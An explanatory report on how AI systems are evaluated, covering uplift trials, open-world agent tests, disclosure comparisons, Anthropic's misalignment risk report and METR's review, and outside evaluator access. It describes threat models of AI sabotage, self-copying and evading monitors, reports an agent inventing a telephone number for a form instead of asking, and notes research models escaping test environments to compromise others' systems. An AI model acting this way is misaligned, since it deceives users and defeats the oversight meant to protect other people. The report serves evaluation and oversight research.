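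The pilot provides stronger evidence that the method is workable than that any of these scores is right. NIST decided which questions belonged to which construct only after the testing, though it intends to choose the questions at the design stage in future. It is also still developing ways to carry uncertainty through the tree. Human annotators had difficulty too, and in 111 of the 964 risk annotations made before calibration, they could not determine whether an application had broken a guardrail.

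### Uplift studies

In an uplift study, researchers randomly assign participants either to have access to an AI system or to be in a control group. The uplift is the difference between the two groups' average results. The Oxford medical trial used this design and found no uplift from models that did very well when tested alone.

Researchers from RAND and several universities interviewed 16 people who had run such studies or were running one in mid-2025 (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026, *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*). The interviews covered 16 studies, 15 of them randomised trials. Six concerned biology or biological risk, and seven examined whether AI could help an attacker in the worst case. The number of participants ranged from under 20 to nearly 5,000, with a median of 110.

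The system under study can change during the trial, which is the problem most specific to AI. One interviewee noticed the same model refusing more requests than before and could not go back to the earlier version. If an update reaches all participants at once, the comparison between groups may remain fair, but it measures the effect of a changing system. If some participants have the old version and others the new one, the difference between versions can distort the result. Researchers can avoid both problems if the provider guarantees a fixed version for the whole study.

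Researchers have to decide what the control group may use, and their choice affects the size of the uplift they measure. The benefits agency would probably find a large uplift if it compared the assistant with a three-week wait for an adviser, and a smaller one if it compared the assistant with the general chatbots that many claimants already use.

Participants in the control group may also use AI secretly. If a share c of them do so and benefit as much as everyone else, the study measures only

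(1 − c) × true uplift.

Suppose 30% of people can complete a dangerous task without AI and 56% can with it. A trial of the median size, with 55 people in each group, has about an 80% chance of detecting that difference. If 30% of the control group cheat by using AI, the measured uplift shrinks from 26 points to 18, and the chance of detecting it falls to about 50%. Cheating therefore makes a dangerous model look safer. Researchers can give the control group restricted laptops, or offer an amnesty after the study and exclude data from those who admit cheating.

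Results also depend on users' skill with AI, which changes over time. An interviewee from an AI company expected little uplift among complete novices, but thought the same people might succeed after six months of learning to use AI. A study of today's users can therefore underestimate what a model will enable over the years it remains available. Researchers can measure skill at recruitment and balance the share of experienced users across both groups. They can also offer training, although the result then applies to trained users.

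Researchers testing dangerous abilities cannot recruit terrorists, so they rely on students or professionals with different motives. They also have to limit the study to certain attack methods, and finding no uplift for one method does not rule out uplift for another. Paskov and colleagues add that published summaries often omit basic details. A reader of a model card may not learn whether participants had a day or a week, or whether they took a multiple-choice exam or made a detailed plan.

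A trial by METR shows why such studies are useful and how quickly their results can become outdated. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025), Becker, Rush and colleagues had 16 developers complete 246 tasks on software projects they knew well, with AI randomly allowed or disallowed for each task. The developers expected AI to reduce their time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had reduced it by 20%, but tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed, so asking the users would have given the wrong answer. Both the tools and the developers' experience with them have changed since then. When METR tried to continue the research, many developers were unwilling to do some tasks without AI, which made it harder to get a representative comparison.

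NIST's draft guide to uplift studies, SP 2400-801, may change after the comment period. Until it is final, researchers can at least report the exact system tested, what the control group was allowed to use, and how experienced the participants were.

### Letting agents work in the world

Agents that work for days on a large task are difficult to test with a benchmark. Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities*, recommend supplementing benchmarks by giving an agent a few long, real tasks and reading the logs closely. These evaluations normally run in a real setting, and people may help the agent with obstacles unrelated to the ability being tested.

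Researchers asked an agent built on Claude Opus 4.6 to develop a simple iPhone app and get it into Apple's App Store. The coding was meant to be easy, and the researchers wanted to know whether the agent could handle accounts, certificates, a privacy policy and Apple's forms. The agent wrote and submitted a breathing-exercise app in about 45 minutes, and Apple approved it ten days later. People had to intervene five times. Four interventions were due to Apple's rules or a software crash, but the other was avoidable, because the agent had lost track of login details it had already received.

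The logs were more informative than the success itself, and included the fact that the agent had invented a telephone number for Apple's form instead of asking for one. The whole project cost about $1,000. Developing and submitting the app cost only $25, and most of the rest went on repeatedly checking whether Apple had replied. Partway through, the agent found a cheaper way to check, which cut its running cost from $35 an hour to $3. Apple approved the app even though its sound switch did nothing, so even real-world acceptance can be a poor measure of quality.

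One success proves that the agent can do the task, but is very little evidence of how often it would succeed. With one success in one attempt, the 95% lower confidence limit on its success rate is only 5%. Kapoor and colleagues accept that open-world evaluations cannot rank models reliably and are hard to reproduce. They see these evaluations mainly as an early warning of abilities that may soon become common, and they notified Apple four weeks before publishing in case agents began to flood the store with apps. The benefits agency needs to know how often the assistant is right, so this kind of evaluation could only supplement its main test.

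Evaluators can get some of the same realism on a larger set of tasks by asking whether a software project's maintainers would accept AI-written code. An automated test checks whether the code works, but maintainers also care whether it is readable, easy to change later and consistent with the rest of the project. In *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), METR reported that maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the changes written by 2024 and 2025 AI agents that passed SWE-bench Verified's automated tests. Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (October 2026) grades newer models by whether a maintainer would merge their work. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 49.1%, the highest score in the comparison Anthropic published in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026).

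Maintainers also reject plenty of code written by people, so the acceptance rate for AI code should be compared with the rate for human code. A rejected change may also take only minutes to fix. Such rejections would matter little to a company that uses AI to prepare first drafts, but they should concern one that wants to publish code without review.

### Is realism worth the cost?

A small realistic test can be more accurate than a large artificial one. If the assistant's accuracy on the telephone line is 82%, the original score of 92% is wrong by ten points, and adding more questions with the same mix would not correct this. Grading 50 random live answers would give an estimate with a standard error of about 5.4 points. Those 50 answers are a better guide than the 400 test questions only when the test is biased by more than about five points.

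The agency has several options that differ in cost and in the gaps they close.

| Method | What becomes realistic | What remains different |
|---|---|---|
| Reweight the existing test | The mix of known question types | Configuration, claimants' behaviour and any new types |
| Put test questions through the live service | Configuration | The questions are old, and nobody acts on the answers |
| Silent trial: the assistant drafts answers to live questions, but advisers send their own | Questions and configuration | Claimants neither reply to the assistant nor act on its answers |
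| Uplift study with volunteers | People's use of the assistant | Volunteers may differ from claimants and have less at stake |
| Phased launch at randomly chosen offices | Almost everything | Early offices may differ from later ones in how they use the assistant |

A phased launch is the most realistic option and need not cost much more than an ordinary launch. Few organisations can introduce a system everywhere at once, and an expert whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed thinks staggered launches are an underused opportunity for research. If the agency randomly chose 20 of its 40 offices to get the assistant first, it could compare how many eligible people received their benefits in each group. Because wrong advice would reach real claimants during the experiment, the agency should run the silent trial first and launch only if the assistant does well.

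Some evidence suggests that laboratory tests predict little about real use. In the Oxford study, neither standard medical benchmarks nor conversations with simulated patients predicted the failures of real users. Simulated patients are cheaper to test with than real people, but they may describe their symptoms much more completely. Kapoor and colleagues write that benchmarks can also underestimate what an agent can do, for example when it fails a task because a website's check for human users blocks it.

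Laboratory tests are still useful despite this evidence. An assistant that gets 72% of complex questions right with complete case files is unlikely to do better when callers leave facts out, unless an adviser corrects it. A low score in favourable conditions can therefore be enough to stop an unsupervised launch, although a high score is not enough to approve one. Laboratory tests also let the agency compare versions quickly and try dangerous cases before they arise in live use.

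The agency can check how well its test predicts accuracy in real use. Before the launch, it could write down a forecast, such as 82% accuracy on the telephone line, and then compare it with its monthly checks of 100 live answers. After three months, a correct forecast should be within about four points of the observed figure, if the answers are independent. If the live figure is 70%, the specialists can look at simple and complex questions separately. A drop in both would suggest a problem with the configuration or missing information from callers, while a drop only in complex questions would suggest that callers' complex cases are harder than those in the test.

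## Do published evaluations meet these requirements, and who checks?

Developers of frontier models usually publish their evaluation results in a system card or model report when they release a model. Outsiders need only the report to check it against a list of what it should contain. Examining the evidence behind it is harder because that requires the developer's cooperation.

### What developers disclose

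In November 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from advanced technology, compared the published reports of eight companies with the elicitation clause of the EU's Code of Practice. The code's examples of suitable methods include more computing power at test time, better tools, fine-tuning and scaffolding (software that organises a model's work over many steps). Three of the eight companies reported using such methods.

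| Method | Anthropic, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | OpenAI, GPT-5 | Google DeepMind, Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| More computing or more attempts | Cyber, weapons and alignment tests | Cyber and AI self-improvement tests | Cyber, AI research and deception tests |
| Scaffolding | Cyber tests | Used, but tests not specified | Cyber, AI research and deception tests |
| Better prompts | Weapons tests | Used, but tests not specified | Weapons and cyber tests |
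| Tools | Weapons and cyber tests | Cyber tests | Cyber tests |
| A version trained not to refuse | Weapons tests | Used, but tests not specified | Not listed |

For the other five, Meta (Llama 4), xAI (Grok-4), DeepSeek (R1), Z.ai (GLM-4.6) and Alibaba Cloud (Qwen3-Max), the entry is "Not Mentioned".

The three companies also differ in how much they disclose about their tests. Google DeepMind disclosed that it gave its model either 43 runs of 45 minutes or 16 runs of two hours on AI research tasks, about 32 hours in total either way. OpenAI disclosed that it used versions of GPT-5 trained not to refuse, but did not say which tests used them, so a reader cannot tell whether refusals lowered a particular score.

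"Not Mentioned" means that a company published nothing on the subject, though it may still have done the work. The five entries are not a list of legal breaches, because Llama 4 and R1 came out before the EU's duties took effect in August 2025, and Meta never signed the code. The comparison measures disclosure rather than quality, since a company could name every method in the table and carry each out badly.

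A companion comparison by the Future of Life Institute (2025) covers what the companies tested. Anthropic ran its final round of safety tests on the released version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 rather than an earlier one. But it prioritized biological risks, and neither it nor any outside evaluator tested the model for chemical risks.

STREAM is a reporting standard for tests of whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. Its designers consulted 23 experts from government, companies, universities and civil society. Developers who follow it explain what each test measures, how they ran it and how the results affected their decisions. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, applied the standard to the reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which were among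 the most detailed of that spring. Each included useful details that the others lacked. All three were weak on examples of the test material and on full lists of elicitation conditions. Example questions may be hazardous to publish, but that does not justify leaving out the number of attempts or the tools a model had.

The EvalEval Coalition's *Evaluation Cards*, a newer project, cover evaluations of every kind. They collect published results and mark missing details, such as the prompts, the settings, the evaluator's identity or the scope within which the score is valid. The coalition treats published results as claims, and a blank field means that nobody has made a claim on that point. An agency buying an assistant could ask the supplier about the blank fields.

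These comparisons, like the review of 445 benchmark papers, depend on what people chose to report. Even a complete report can contain a conclusion that its evidence doesn't support.

### Anthropic's risk report and METR's review

In its August 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic assessed the risk of "misalignment in high-stakes settings", meaning that a model might use its access inside an organisation to tamper with systems or decisions there, making serious harm more likely later. The assessment mainly covered Claude Mythos 5 and Model 2, a slightly more capable internal model, as they stood on 15 July. Anthropic rated the risk "low", up from "very low" in the previous rating (blog post on *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, 2026).

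Anthropic considered eight ways the harm could occur, including sabotage of safety research, hidden weaknesses in code, and a model copying itself to outside computers. It then distinguished three kinds of misalignment. The risk from each is roughly the chance that it exists, times the harm it would lead to, times the chance that safeguards fail to stop that harm.

| Kind of misalignment | Does it exist? | Expected harm | Would safeguards stop it? |
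|---|---|---|---|
| Already known | Yes | Low | Likely |
| Unknown, severe, present in most situations | Very unlikely | No separate claim | Somewhat likely |
| Unknown, severe, present only in some situations | No separate claim | Low | Likely |

Much of the table depends on the further claim that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities (the ability to undermine oversight on purpose). The absence of any sign of severe misalignment is good evidence that there is none if a model cannot hide misbehaviour, but several entries become doubtful together if it can. Suppose three independent checks would each miss a misaligned model 10% of the time, so that all three would miss it once in a thousand cases. If there is also a 5% chance that the model can evade all three, the overall chance of missing it rises to about 5.1%, about 50 times as high.

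Anthropic's claim about safeguards relies partly on the argument that a misaligned model would probably make several harmful attempts, and that monitors would notice at least one. By the pass@k formula, monitors with a 20% chance of catching any single attempt have an 89% chance of catching at least one of ten independent attempts. With a 5% chance per attempt, that figure falls to 40%. The argument therefore depends on how good the monitors are, and it gives little assurance about harm that needs only one successful attempt.

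Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They relied solely on the internal version of the report and called their review relatively lightweight. Their best guess was that the risk was low, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and much less because of safeguards or alignment training. They described the report as "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and they were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version also led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

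The two verdicts are compatible because ruling out misalignment would require good evidence about what Anthropic's models would do, while limited capabilities mean only that the models could not do much damage if they tried. Those limits stop being reassuring as models improve. Anthropic acknowledges in its report's limitations that capabilities might change suddenly with scale.

The doubt about detection applies even to Anthropic's claim that the risk was low. If Anthropic's methods would have produced much the same findings for a dangerous model as for a safe one, the findings are no reason to believe that the model is safe. METR's phrase "ruling out" arguably sets too high a standard, since Anthropic claimed only that the risk was low, and nobody yet knows how to prove that misalignment is impossible.

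Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review but did neither. After Anthropic sent feedback, Jurkovic and colleagues made minor changes, mostly to wording, and kept all their conclusions.

METR had reached a similar split verdict in May, when it reviewed Anthropic's February argument that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research and development (METR, 2026). It found that a staff survey was too small and loosely worded to support the argument, and that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR said it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion from the report alone. It agreed because of later evidence, including its own tests and the lack of any public sign that the model had automated a key field.

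### From test results to a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. It resembles Kane's validation argument, in which a score supports a decision only if every inference between them holds. Anthropic's risk report has this form.

OpenAI has also introduced safety cases, described in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026). It now requires one review before a model moves from research to use by staff and another before release. Separate reviews make sense because the decisions rest on different claims. A test of how well a chatbot refuses dangerous requests from the public provides little evidence about whether an internal agent might damage the company's systems.

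Evaluation results can support three arguments in such a case. A developer may argue that the model is unable to cause the harm, and cite low scores on capability tests, which are only as reliable as the elicitation. It may argue that safeguards would stop the harm, and cite exercises in which testers try to get past the monitors. Or it may argue that the model would not attempt the harm, and cite alignment tests, which evaluation awareness can distort. If all three arguments rely on the same tests, a flaw in those tests can weaken all of them.

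Cotra doubts that outsiders can yet audit safety cases in the usual sense. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), Cotra writes that companies do not make structured, standardised claims about risk that anyone could cleanly verify or refute, and that there are no settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to undermine human control. A good score on an alignment benchmark may only mean that training taught the model to do well on such benchmarks. Without agreed rules like those an accountant uses to check accounts, an evaluator of a safety case relies mostly on judgement. Cotra concludes that the evidence should be public, so that other researchers can dispute that judgement and standards can develop as they do.

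### What an outside evaluator needs

Some laws and codes now require outside evaluators or auditors, but the Code of Practice says only that their access must be "appropriate". Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, propose three levels of access to make this more precise. They match each level to one of the code's standards for appropriate access but expect the match to change over time.

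| Level | Access to the model | Information | Standard in the code | When it might suit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box: send prompts and read outputs, sometimes with the model's reasoning | Minimal | Best practice | A minor update, or a model with low systemic risk |
| AL2 | Grey-box: some internals as well, such as the probability of each possible next word | Substantial | State of the art | A significant jump in capabilities |
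| AL3 | White-box: full access to internals, including the ability to fine-tune | Comprehensive | More innovative processes | A step change in capabilities, or a release that depends on the result |

Besides helping to expose sandbagging, deeper access can make a test more precise. When a model answers a multiple-choice question without written reasoning, an evaluator who sees its probabilities can read its chance of a right answer directly instead of estimating it from repeated attempts. In Miller's example, random variation between attempts made up two thirds of the variance, and using the probabilities would remove that share without more attempts.

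Evaluators need to know how the developer tested a model so they can look for what those tests missed. They also need time to write new tests, fix broken ones and repeat surprising results. Charnock and colleagues note that Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5, when the Code of Practice's guideline is 20 business days.

Even at AL3, evaluators would come too late if they saw only the finished model. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of the final version could not have caught the problem behind a recent incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, because it arose much earlier in development. A company may also use a model internally for months before releasing it. Many risks depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitors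 cover every use of the model, which evaluators cannot test by sending prompts. Apollo Research therefore wants "embedded" evaluators, who work inside a company with the same access as its employees. It has an interest in the outcome because it is preparing to do such work itself.

Anthropic has begun such an arrangement. On 15 October it announced that six people from METR were getting company hardware, a place to work, and nearly the same access to tools and systems as its own risk team. Anthropic has no veto over METR's risk analysis under this arrangement, according to a Japanese news report by 春夏冬 (2026), *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限*. Jurkovic and colleagues had worked under the older terms, without this access.

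Whether METR is independent enough is disputed. SE Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR has too few staff and Anthropic can withdraw its access at any time. SE Gyges also quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees. An accountant with comparable ties to a client would probably have to decline the audit. METR's willingness to criticise Anthropic's reports is some evidence that these ties do not decide its conclusions, but it does not show that METR would keep its access after a finding that threatened a major release.

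More than 100 researchers and heads of organisations signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), which addresses several of these worries. Under its conditions:

- Companies may not own or govern the evaluators, have other significant business with them, or make payment depend on what they find.
- Several organisations with different expertise take part, and they may publish their disagreements.
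- Evaluators can speak directly to the company's board.
- Evaluators have protection from retaliatory lawsuits, and funding that continues after an unflattering report.

The condition about several organisations also has a statistical justification, which is stronger when they use different methods. In the earlier example, one reassuring result from a weak test lowered the chance that a model had a dangerous ability from 30% to about 18%. If a second evaluator repeated that test with the same weak prompts, another reassuring result would barely change the estimate. A reassuring result from a different test, equally weak but with unrelated flaws, would lower it to about 10%.

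The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed system of outside assessment could neglect the harms that affect people most, or protect companies more than the public. For example, a firm could respond to a complaint about discrimination by citing a favourable review that covered only catastrophic risk.

### When outsiders see the evidence but readers do not

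Embedded evaluators may learn much that they cannot share. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) asks how to ensure that the new access produces useful results. METR's first large assessment under high access shows why the distinction between access and evidence matters.

For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic let METR publish its main conclusions but redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could still disclose the redactions and whether its findings depended on them, and it published a table of the evidence it could and could not discuss. METR wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so readers have to trust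 its interpretation as well as its honesty.

The companion review shows that a public statement can leave out how uncertain an estimate is. Anthropic had stated publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that in the private version Anthropic gave a central estimate just below 2 and called it plausible that the true figure was higher, although it thought the estimate more likely too high than too low. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. The threshold in Anthropic's safety policy is a factor of 2. An estimate of 1.97 with wide uncertainty is inconclusive about that threshold, just as 92% was for the benefits assistant, but "not yet" conveys much more confidence. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed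 that catastrophic risk from the July models was low but thought it plausible that the models had crossed the company's early warning threshold.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta disclosed that research models had got out of their test environments and compromised other organisations' systems. In *Who checks what AI can do?*, published in *Science*, Holz credits the companies for reporting this but objects that nobody outside them could have discovered, reproduced or verified it. Replication needs the same model, and outsiders could not use these research models. Even a released model may change or disappear before a second team can repeat a test, so Charnock and colleagues recommend lasting access to fixed versions.

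Developers have real reasons to be cautious about giving evaluators access. Charnock and colleagues point out that an evaluator could work out a model's size and design from its output probabilities, or carry know-how from one company to the next. Knowledge of how to bypass a safeguard would help attackers if it leaked. A dishonest evaluator could also misuse a model that never refuses. Staff must also set up and supervise the access, often just before a release, when they are busiest.

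Several proposals would protect both sides:

- **Controlled tools.** Evaluators run white-box tests through an interface without being able to copy the model. Secure enclaves, which are protected areas of a computer, can hide even more from each party, but they still require everyone to be online at once and are not yet efficient enough for large-scale use.
- **Ordinary audit controls.** Companies in other industries use temporary accounts, logs of every file opened, confidential reading rooms and a single contact person.
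- **Narrow redaction.** Under the AI Evaluator Forum's conditions, companies could redact findings only for a limited time and only to protect critical interests, such as intellectual property, privacy and security.
- **Protection for the test.** SecureBio, which tests models for biological risks, gives developers only summary scores, so that they cannot tune a model to particular tasks, and forbids them to train on its questions. It publishes its own report beside the company's, and corrects its errors in public.

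None of these fully answers Holz, because a confidential check replaces trust in the company with trust in the evaluator. But a second evaluator could repeat a secret test under the same controls and publish only whether the result held. This would at least make the first evaluator's mistakes easier to find.

For most organisations the obstacles are much smaller. The benefits agency cannot publish its claimants' files, but it can let an outside specialist read them in confidence. Suppose 16 of the 368 answers its grader accepted are wrong. A specialist who regrades 50 of the accepted answers, chosen at random, has a 91% chance of finding at least one of the errors. The specialist would not need the supplier's cooperation or access to the model.
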